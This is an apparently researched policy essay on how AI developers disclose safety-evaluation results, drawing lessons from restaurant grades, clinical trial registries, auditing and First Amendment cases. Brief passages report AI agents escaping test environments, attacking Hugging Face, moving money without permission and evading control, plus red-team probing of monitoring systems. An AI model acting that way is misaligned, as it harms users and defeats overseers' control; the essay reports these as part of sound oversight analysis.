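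In the earlier pricing example, a seller earned 5 more per buyer from ten extra points of safety when half its customers could read the results. If only 0.2% read them, it would earn 0.02 more. System cards are long, so the share of chatbot users who study one is unlikely to be much higher than 0.2%.

Marotta-Wurgler, in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that disclosing a licence more prominently had little effect on how many shoppers read it. Those who did read it were equally likely to buy whether its terms were fair or one-sided.

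The study does not show that software licences were unfair, because companies may also worry about their reputations. A single reader who finds an outrageous clause can tell a journalist, and millions of customers may then hear about it without opening the licence. The same could happen with an alarming test result. But this depends on one competent reader and a good deal of publicity, rather than on many customers comparing products.

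*The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes using a standard warning box to make better use of people's limited attention. Sellers could enforce unexpected, unfavourable terms only if they listed them in the box, with the most important first. They would have to leave out terms that were at least as good as customers expected. An AI developer could apply the same rule to its test results. Users probably do not need to hear that a chatbot sometimes gets facts wrong, but many would be surprised to learn that an agent had moved money without permission in tests.

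### Clinical trials that go unreported

Few patients read the results of clinical trials, but doctors and the people who write treatment guidelines need them. When researchers publish successes and withhold failures, a drug can look better than it is. A 2007 US law therefore requires the sponsors of certain trials to post their results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of the trial's main completion date. The government did not have a rule clarifying which trials the law covers until 2017.

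DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), checked every trial they could identify as due under the new rule. By September 2019, 4,209 trials should have reported. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of them, or 63.8% including late results. The share on time had not risen since July 2018. Companies reported on time more often than universities and other non-industry sponsors, while trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest share on time, at 31.4%.

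The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day until it complies, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, so a one-year delay could cost $3.65 million. But DeVito and colleagues saw no sign that regulators had taken any enforcement action, and they thought this was a likely reason for the poor compliance.

A more recent FDA analysis found no results for 29.6% of eligible studies, according to Clinical Leader (2026), which is only a little better than the 36.2% in DeVito and colleagues' sample. The two figures may not be comparable, because the FDA counted studies it considered "highly likely" to be covered by the reporting rules, according to *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner. On 30 March 2026, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared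 to lack the required results, asking them to comply voluntarily.

Still, Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticisms apply much less to this law than to most others, because it doesn't depend on patients reading anything. Specialists can combine the results of many trials into better guidelines, and patients benefit when their doctors follow them. The law has fallen short mainly because many sponsors ignored it, and a government can enforce a law more easily than it can teach the public to read trial data.

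### An adviser who admits a conflict of interest

Disclosure can also change how the people who disclose behave. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore demonstrated this in a laboratory experiment published in 2005. Participants estimated the value of coins in jars they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from other participants who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate. Others earned more when the estimates were high, and only some of the people they advised knew about this conflict of interest.

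Cain and colleagues found that advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more when the conflict was disclosed. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough, so disclosure left them with worse estimates. Suppose, using invented figures, that a jar contains $20. An adviser with an undisclosed conflict suggests $24, and the listener believes him. When the conflict is disclosed, the adviser suggests $28 and the listener takes off $2, so the estimate rises to $26. The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate more to make up for the discount they expect, or because they feel free to once the listener has been warned.

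Users who learn that a developer tested its own model face the same difficulty, since they know they should discount the results but not by how much. Whether disclosure would make developers exaggerate is less clear, because the advisers in the experiment had no reputation to protect and faced no penalty for bad advice, whereas rivals and researchers can attack a developer's published claims for years. Nobody appears to have tested whether developers who admit the limits of their evaluations then feel freer to release risky models.

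### How AI evaluation results compare

These cases suggest five conditions that help disclosure work. The measure should be comparable between sellers, and readers should be able to act on it and should bear the harm if they ignore it. Someone independent should do the measuring, and someone should enforce the duty to disclose. There are too few cases to prove that these conditions cause success, but they are a useful guide to where AI disclosure is weak.

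| Disclosure | Comparable measure | Reader able to act | Harm falls on reader | Independent measurement | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene grades | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by county inspectors | Inspectors issue the cards |
| Surgeons' death rates | Mostly, after adjustment | Yes, except in emergencies | Yes | Yes, by the state | The state publishes the figures |
| Software licences | No | Yes, but almost nobody reads them | Yes | No | Courts can reject some terms |
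| Trial results | Mostly | Yes, for specialists | No, mainly on patients | No | Large fines, apparently unused by 2019 |
| AI evaluation results under SB 53 | No | Partly | Rarely | Not required | Fines of up to $1 million |

The surgeons' report cards met nearly all of these conditions and still hurt sicker patients. Another condition is therefore that the published figure must be harder to improve by manipulation than by better work. AI evaluation results are at least as easy to manipulate as surgeons' death rates were, because developers can choose the test, whereas surgeons could choose only their patients.

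The most obvious gap is that SB 53 sets no common scale for comparing AI developers. Los Angeles inspectors deducted the same points for the same violation at every restaurant, five for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches, so a diner could prefer an A to a B without knowing anything about food safety. A common set of tests for AI would help, although the cluster of restaurants at exactly 90 suggests that many models would soon score just above any official pass mark.

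Users can act on AI evaluation results only to some extent. Someone with a chatbot subscription can switch almost as easily as a diner who dislikes a restaurant's grade can eat elsewhere. But an employee often has to use the model their employer chose, and a firm that has built its software around one model may need months to replace it. Even people who are free to switch will rarely see the results when choosing a model, though an alert like the one on Yelp could change that.

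The hardest condition to meet is that the person reading the disclosure must be the one at risk, and writing the disclosure more clearly does not help with this. Diners avoid a dirty restaurant because they don't want to get ill, whereas the catastrophes that SB 53 covers would mostly hurt people other than the user reading the disclosure. Disclosure to users is more likely to work for harms that users would suffer themselves, such as unauthorised payments or bad medical advice.

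Like the sponsors of clinical trials, AI developers report their own results. But trial sponsors must register their trials, which allowed DeVito and colleagues to count the missing results. AI developers have no such register for safety tests, so outsiders cannot tell how many tests a company ran and left out of its report. A public list of planned evaluations, with dangerous details removed, would be fairly cheap and would let outsiders see which results were missing.

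Enforcement will probably be harder for AI than for trials. A computer program can identify late trial results by comparing completion dates with the registry, but an official needs expert help and access to the full results to decide whether a two-sentence summary of a virology test is misleading. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also much smaller than the $3.65 million that a year's delay could cost a trial sponsor, and more than a third of trials went unreported even under the threat of that larger fine. DeVito and colleagues suggest that, until regulators act, a public audit of each sponsor's compliance may help, and they maintain one online. Someone could do the same for AI by checking every new model's report against the items the law requires and naming the developers that leave any out.

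## Auditors, evaluators and summaries that read results for users

County inspectors in Los Angeles checked restaurant kitchens and left a grade card for the window, so diners didn't have to inspect the kitchens themselves. AI evaluation results could reach users in the same way, without users having to understand a virology score, if someone competent assessed the results and passed on a simple verdict. This intermediary would need to see enough of the evidence, judge it honestly and influence either users' choices or the developer.

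### Who reads the results

Some governments test models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute tests many models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 the US government announced that it would do the same with models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). These tests are mainly for governments. The UK institute's mission, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, is to equip governments with an understanding of how safe these systems are, so users benefit only if ministers act on the findings or the institute publishes them.

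Private evaluators such as METR do similar work. Companies often call all of them "third parties", but *FLARE-AI* (2026) reserves that term for independent evaluators and calls those under contract to the developer "second parties". The distinction matters because there is little outside evaluation. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. Some of the outside evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators also often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Tern's invented evaluator, who asked for more time, was in a fairly typical position.

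Raters turn what they read into a grade that users can easily understand. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) graded companies on whether they had published the policies they promised at the Seoul summit. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, and six companies got an F. Because the grades measured only whether companies had published these policies, a company with an F might still have had a fairly harmless model.

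Raters, like companies that grade themselves, can have a stake in the results. Mediafax's *Practicile de siguranță ale companiilor de inteligență artificială nu respectă standardele globale* reported that when the Future of Life Institute released its index in December 2025, its president, Max Tegmark, complained that American AI companies were less regulated than restaurants. An organisation that wants stricter rules has some reason to grade harshly. The institute reduces this worry by leaving the grading to a panel of outside experts.

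Journalists can explain what experts disagree about. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) takes a few minutes to read and warns, as few launch announcements do, that tests often fail to predict a model's real-world behavior. Journalists also uncover facts that no system card includes. But they rarely test models themselves, so the quality of their verdicts depends on the experts they consult.

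An insurer has a more direct reason to judge well, because it loses money if it underestimates the risk. A small firm could learn something about a chatbot from the price of insuring against its mistakes. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that some insurers want to exclude AI risks from their policies and are waiting for governments to decide whether they may. No insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, so premiums would mostly reflect ordinary losses.

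### The case for auditing

Raters and journalists mostly work from what developers choose to publish. Brundage and colleagues argue that this can never be enough. To judge how far to trust a safety claim, people need to know the exact test conditions and whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Much of this evidence is confidential, often for good reasons, and much of the rest means little without expert judgement. Companies that check their own work also have a poor record in other industries. Brundage and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to examine the private evidence and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on, as accountants do with a company's books.

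The argument about the limits of publication is persuasive, but publication is still needed because other specialists can challenge an auditor's conclusion only if some of the evidence is public. The paper's nearly fifty authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and might gain work from an audit requirement.

The proposed audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They would also cover addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, which SB 53 leaves out.

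Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. At Level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at Level 4, so no auditor can give users that assurance today. The numbering could also mislead people used to restaurant grades, who might assume that Level 1 is the best.

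Audit conclusions also go out of date. A developer can change a model, its safeguards or the software around it at any time, so a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. For users, the simplest version would be an expiry date, or a notice that the developer has changed the model since the audit.

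### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluators test a model by sending it prompts over the internet, so they cannot see how the company uses the model internally or whether anyone responds to alarms from its monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside the developer's offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already have inspectors on site.

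METR first tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The chief executives of both companies have since committed to embedded assessments, and Anthropic's has promised a continuing arrangement.

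What the public learns from such an assessment depends on the terms of publication. Charnock and colleagues describe four options:

1. The developer and the evaluator publish nothing.
2. They state only that the assessment took place.
3. They publish a summary.
4. They publish a detailed report.

A bare statement might be worse for lay readers than no statement, because many would take it to mean that the evaluators had found nothing wrong. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer would see the report first and could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. The evaluator would tell readers whether the removals affected the conclusions. The developer would then publish a list of the recommendations it intended to adopt and later report its progress.

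Detailed reports would mostly serve specialists, and users would still need a short version. But users need no expertise to follow a promise to fix a named weakness by a certain date, which is rare in this field.

### The White House Accord

None of the three state disclosure laws requires an audit before 2028, when Illinois's requirement takes effect. Until then, the main American commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

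Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

On 3 December the White House announced dates for some of these steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

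These dates leave four weeks to hire an auditor and include no date for publishing the auditor's findings. The Accord does not name a common auditor or specify a single testing method, so one company's auditor might spend months working with unrestricted models while another's spends a week reading policies. Users would see only that both companies had an auditor. The Accord may still make the companies safer, since a board that receives a bad report may act on it, but it promises users very little information.

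### When an institute loses access

An intermediary that depends on voluntary access can lose it. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to UK AISI. IT Pro reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that some people in Britain feared only the US government would review frontier AI in future.

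Anthropic does not appear to have given a public reason. It declined to comment to the Financial Times, although a week earlier it had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. UK AISI did not get an explanation either, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Anthropic did tell the institute that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

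The most likely explanation is a request from the White House. Later that month, Politico reported that American officials had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, a senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But UK AISI tested OpenAI's Astra before its September release, so the policy cannot have been quite that consistent. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes Anthropic's refusal to the White House's request.

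Britain regained access in October after its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for it. UK AISI's study of attacks on outsiders includes results for Mythos 5.1, so the institute eventually tested that model, but people who relied on the institute had no verdict from it when the model came out. American reviewers could have provided one, but in August the White House would not say whether it would even publish the framework for its reviews, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

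### What developers do with the findings

Users can benefit from an evaluation they never hear about if it leads the developer to fix something. Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that this happens in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026). They collected reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026.

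| What Casper and colleagues counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific and proportionate company response on the public record | 154 |

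The last figure is 86% of the significant-risk findings. Governments did little more. Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, with binding action in only one case.

A company's action counted as a response only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and attributed it to the finding. The 86% of warnings with no counted response could therefore include flaws that a company fixed quietly, or fixed publicly without crediting the evaluator. The share that companies ignored could be much lower, but the public record doesn't show how much lower.

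Even so, an unpublished fix leaves users in a weak position, because no outsider can check that it works. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes requiring a company to document what it did about each problem and explain why. The independent verifier would then retest the system and check that the fix had not caused related faults. A separate body would oversee the verifiers.

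Under the same proposal, the developer and the oversight body would get the full report, while a business that uses the model would get the findings relevant to its own use, without the developer's trade secrets. A firm that uses a chatbot for its accounts would probably find this much more useful than a system card, since it would learn how the model performs on accounts. Individual subscribers would still depend on what someone chose to publish.

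### Cards with context and several versions

A verdict is hard to weigh without knowing how the intermediary reached it. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, list six things that an evaluation report should explain:

- who the auditors are and what expertise they have
- what they tested, and when the findings will go out of date
- how they tested it
- what access, time and money they had
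- who chose them and who paid them
- whether anyone independent reviewed the work, with a summary for non-technical readers

They scored 20 reports published from 2023 to 2025 on each item, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the auditors had tested, their highest score, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on selection and payment. The scores measure openness rather than quality, so a report that admitted having no outside review, and justified this, could get full marks for that item. Many of the reports were developers' accounts of their own tests, so the conflict of interest is obvious even if the report doesn't mention it.

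The omissions are unfortunate because a lay reader can understand who paid an auditor far more easily than they can judge whether the auditor chose good virus tasks. A law could require every report to state the omitted facts in a few lines at the top.

*Evaluation Cards* describes software for reading a database of published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The software presents the same record differently to researchers and to readers interested in policy. It flags missing settings and incomplete documentation, shows whether the developer or an outsider reported a score, and warns when two scores may not be comparable. In the database, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

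Such flags can stop readers from trusting a number that nobody could reproduce, though a fully documented test may still be a poor one.

### AI models as readers

An AI model can read a 200-page system card far faster than any human expert and answer a particular user's question. No published study appears to have tested whether models do this well enough to advise the public on safety.

The closest evidence is indirect. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models could judge research, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety work. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error with 92 pairs is about ten points, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, which did no better, and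 GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

Choosing between research proposals requires judging which work will turn out to be valuable, whereas much of what users want to know from a safety report is already on the page. A model could probably tell a reader of Tern's long summary that the score of 0.78 came from a version without safeguards. The TASTE results are a reason to doubt the model's answer when the user asks whether the virus tasks were any good, because that also requires a specialist's judgement of research.

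Professional evaluators have already had trouble using AI to read material for them. During the investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood had so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues list this as one of the investigation's limitations.

Fable also has a conflict of interest when a user asks it about its own system card. A rival's model avoids that conflict but may have the opposite bias. The user can at least ask for page numbers and check a few. He could also give the model a checklist such as STREAM and ask what the report leaves out, since a model that only summarises a report will probably repeat its omissions.

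### Who judges the intermediary

Users who cannot judge a developer's experts may be no better at judging an auditor, and any expert brought in to vouch for the auditor could raise the same problem. A sceptic who has worked with the advocacy group ControlAI argues in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* that evaluation organisations claim to be independent of AI companies but are not, and that they relieve companies of the burden of proving that their products are safe.

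The funding data and companies' power over access give this objection some force. But users need to know less about an auditor than they would about virology. Suppose a user thinks a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that each available auditor passes 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones, and that the auditors make their mistakes independently.

| What happened | Chance that a dangerous model gets this result | Chance that a safe model gets it | Chance of danger afterwards |
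|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor, whom the developer did not choose, passed the model | 30% | 90% | 8% |
| The developer tried five auditors and published the best verdict | 83% | Nearly 100% | 17% |
| Two auditors, whom the developer did not choose, both passed it | 9% | 81% | 3% |

The auditors are equally competent in every row. When the developer can try one auditor after another, a pass is almost no evidence of safety, because a dangerous model fails only if all five auditors reject it. Users can understand this without scientific knowledge if somebody discloses how many auditors the developer approached. But the reports in Staufer and colleagues' sample explained auditor selection and payment less than any other topic.

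Independence rules are therefore the most urgent answer to the regress. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms that prevent companies from choosing an auditor for a favourable verdict. They also propose a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction, and new ways to pay auditors so that their income depends less on the companies they examine. For example, a state could charge every large developer a fee and assign the auditors itself, much as New York will charge large developers for its new office.

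Accreditation would spare users from judging each auditor separately. Brundage and colleagues' model for this is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after auditors had approved misleading accounts at Enron and WorldCom. A similar body for AI could withdraw accreditation from careless auditors. Users would still have to trust that body to judge auditors well.

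The body could earn that trust by giving every auditor models with known hidden faults, like those in UK AISI's exercise, and publishing the scores. Lay people could understand that finding eight faults out of ten is better than finding two. The planted faults might differ from real ones, and auditors might learn to look for the kind that the body usually plants. Even so, the scores would give users a track record without waiting for a disaster.

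Liability could make auditors careful even if users knew nothing about them, because auditors would have to pay damages for negligent verdicts. Liability would work better for stolen money than for a pandemic, because no small evaluation organisation could pay for the damage a pandemic causes. Too much liability might also drive good evaluators out of the field or make their conclusions vague. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, without leaving a gap in which nobody is liable.

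Publishing disagreements between evaluators takes the least effort and may help specialists the most. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but rejected some of its reasoning, which a single pass mark would have hidden. Such comparisons are scarce. In the database behind *Evaluation Cards*, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported comparable scores, the scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. Users who see two competent evaluators disagree may not know which is right, but they have good reason to be less confident in either.

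Agreement among the experts on auditing should also count for somewhat less, because five of the papers in favour of more outside scrutiny share an author and so are not five independent opinions. Stephen Casper is an author of the Belfer study, *Audit Cards*, *Frontier AI Auditing* and the papers on external access and embedded assessments. Anka Reuel is an author of three of those five, as well as *Evaluation Cards*. Such overlap is natural in a young field and does not make their arguments wrong.

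## Secrecy, selective testing and compelled speech

Even an honest auditor could not safely publish some test results. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

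### Results that would help an attacker

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm. A new attack on widely used encryption is an example, because criminals could use it long before everyone had replaced the encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have more warning than most, expect to finish moving their systems to safer standards in the first half of 2027.

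Most safety results are much less hazardous than this. Knowing that Tern, the invented model, scored 0.78 on 40 virus tasks would not help a terrorist, although the wording of the 20 dangerous requests it answered, out of 500, might help a great deal. Published scores carry some risk because an attacker could use them to pick the most capable model with the weakest safeguards, but he could also find that model by trying several.

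The usual solution is tiered disclosure, in which governments see the most, affected companies or vetted specialists see less, and the public gets little more than the conclusion. In the case of the cryptography findings, the National Security Agency (NSA) knew about the discoveries. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" but could not give all the details yet, according to the Associated Press' *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Everyone else got only an instruction to move to the government's post-quantum encryption standards, which rest on different mathematics. An organisation can follow that instruction without understanding the weakness, so in this respect the announcement served lay readers better than most system cards do.

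The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and US agencies reached a similar view after consulting them, but other specialists cannot check these judgements and still have to take them on trust. Specialists could check much more in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone with the code could verify the HAWK attack by running it for a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme. The AES attack was harder to verify. A computer-checked proof can help with such results, but a human expert often has to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

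The government may also have its own reasons to keep a weakness secret, because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. The agency reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, though they appear to be continuing, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

A company that keeps a method secret could still tell the public that it had found something serious, who outside the company had checked it, what users should do, and when it would reconsider publishing the rest. The joint statement covers much of this but gives no date for publishing more. Without a rule requiring these disclosures, a company could withhold an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous, and only someone with access to the full result could check that claim.

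### Choosing an easier test

A company can also avoid publishing bad results by not running the tests that might produce them. Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts this in general terms, and an example with invented numbers shows how it could happen in safety testing.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a serious flaw. An easy test costs nothing and finds the flaw, if it exists, 20% of the time. A demanding test costs $1 million and finds it 80% of the time. Neither test gives false alarms. It costs $10 million to fix the flaw before release, but a model released with the flaw will cost the developer $40 million. If results stay private, the developer's expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

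Easy test: 0.04 × 10 + 0.16 × 40 = 6.8

Demanding test: 1 + 0.16 × 10 + 0.04 × 40 = 4.2

The developer chooses the demanding test. Now suppose the law requires the developer to publish every flaw it finds, including those it has fixed, and each disclosure costs it $30 million in lost business.

| Test | Expected cost if results are private | Expected cost if the developer must publish | Chance that a flawed model reaches the public |
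|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | $6.8 million | $8 million | 16% |
| Demanding | $4.2 million | $9 million | 4% |

The developer now saves $1 million by choosing the easy test, and the public is four times as likely to get a flawed model. The published record would still look better, because the easy test gives a clean result 96% of the time and the demanding one 84%.

Customers who understood the tests could correct this by paying more for a model that passed the demanding test, since they would know it has a 5% chance of being flawed, compared with 17% for a model that passed the easy one. Lay customers see a clean result in both cases, so the incentive to choose the easy test is strongest when most customers are lay people.

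If the law prescribes the demanding test, the developer can no longer choose the easy one, and the chance of a flawed release goes back to 4%. But developers will learn to train their models for a prescribed test, which will then find fewer flaws. They can also run the test without trying hard to elicit flaws.

An outside tester whom the developer did not choose has no reason to hold back. Outside testing also gives the developer more reason to look for flaws itself. Suppose the outsider will run the demanding test on the finished model and publish any flaw. A developer that waits for that test, and pays for it, has an expected cost of $9 million. If it first pays to run the same test privately and fixes what it finds, its expected cost falls to $5.2 million, assuming the outsider finds nothing new. This incentive works only if the developer does not have to publish flaws it fixed before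 the outside test. The law could require it to report those flaws confidentially to a regulator, so that someone outside the company still learns from them.

There appears to be no published evidence that an AI developer has chosen an easier test, or skipped one, because it would have to publish the result. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations in the summer of 2026, but Fortune (2026) reported that they did so to add monitoring and guardrails after their models broke out of test environments. Anthropic stopped running trials with volunteers between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but it released both models after SB 53 came into force, so the law does not obviously explain the change.

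The lack of evidence that companies skip tests to avoid disclosing the results is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders can rarely tell when a company has decided against a test. Companies do have a motive to skip them, since a developer that never counts its failures has no figure to give the authorities. OpenAI's count of the times it lost control of its agents in testing ended up in the California Attorney General's complaint.

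### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53's public reports leave out models used only internally, including any that a company thinks too dangerous to release. This gap became more important in November 2026, when Axios published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. Axios had more than two dozen sources, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The sources described a debate over whether to keep future frontier models internal, and some insiders wanted training to stop altogether. Some also described tests in which the models were difficult or at times impossible to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*.

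The sources were anonymous, and others inside the companies believe the problem can be fixed. Test results could help outsiders decide who is right, but public reports may be least informative about the models that developers worry about most.

An internal model can affect people outside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in November that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models OpenAI had not released. Internal models may also influence public products. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If a company trains a public model on data from an internal model, or lets the internal model write its software, the internal model's faults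 could pass to the public one.

Anthropic's account of Model 2 shows that a company can publish something about an internal model without releasing it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it never intends to release, so requiring a report on every internal model would bury the important reports. It would be better to require one when staff start to rely heavily on a model more capable than anything the company sells.

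Such a report would do little for users as customers, since they cannot choose or avoid Model 2. It would inform them as citizens, along with the specialists and officials who might act on it. That is a respectable purpose, but it may be harder to defend in American courts than informing customers.

### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to ban it, and it protects companies. How much a state can make a company publish depends largely on which of three tests a court applies.

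| Test | Speech it covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Purely factual and uncontroversial information about a company's own goods or services | The rule is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, justified and not unduly burdensome |
| *Central Hudson* | Other commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
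| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech, including opinions | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

The first test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer. He advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require him to say so because the information was a plain fact about his own services and leaving it out could mislead people.

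In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a California law about pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion. The law made licensed centres post a notice about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but it concerned a controversial subject and services the centres did not provide themselves. Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they were unlicensed. The Court found that this requirement would probably fail even under *Zauderer*, because California had not shown a real need for it and the notice could drown out a centre's own message. But the Court added that it was not questioning "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products", which helps anyone defending SB 53.

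In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found requirements in two state laws probably unconstitutional. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* made large social media companies report to the state on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* made online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material and plan how to reduce the risk. The court applied strict scrutiny rather than *Zauderer* in both cases because the companies would have had to give opinions on contested questions. The child-safety reports would have gone to the state confidentially, but that did not change the result.

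SB 53 looks uncomfortably like the law in *NetChoice*, because both make companies assess risks and describe their plans to reduce them. The main difference is that deciding what content is harmful to a child often means judging speech, while testing whether a model can break into a computer network does not.

### xAI's suit over training data

A challenge to another California law, AB 2013, could decide how far these precedents reach. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets and is too vague.

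Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he was inclined to think the law met *Zauderer*'s conditions. But he noted that the Supreme Court had made little use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, so he applied *Central Hudson*. He found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning under that test but had not shown it was likely to.

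xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of the company's argument and mentioned recent rulings in favour of disclosure laws, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, noted.

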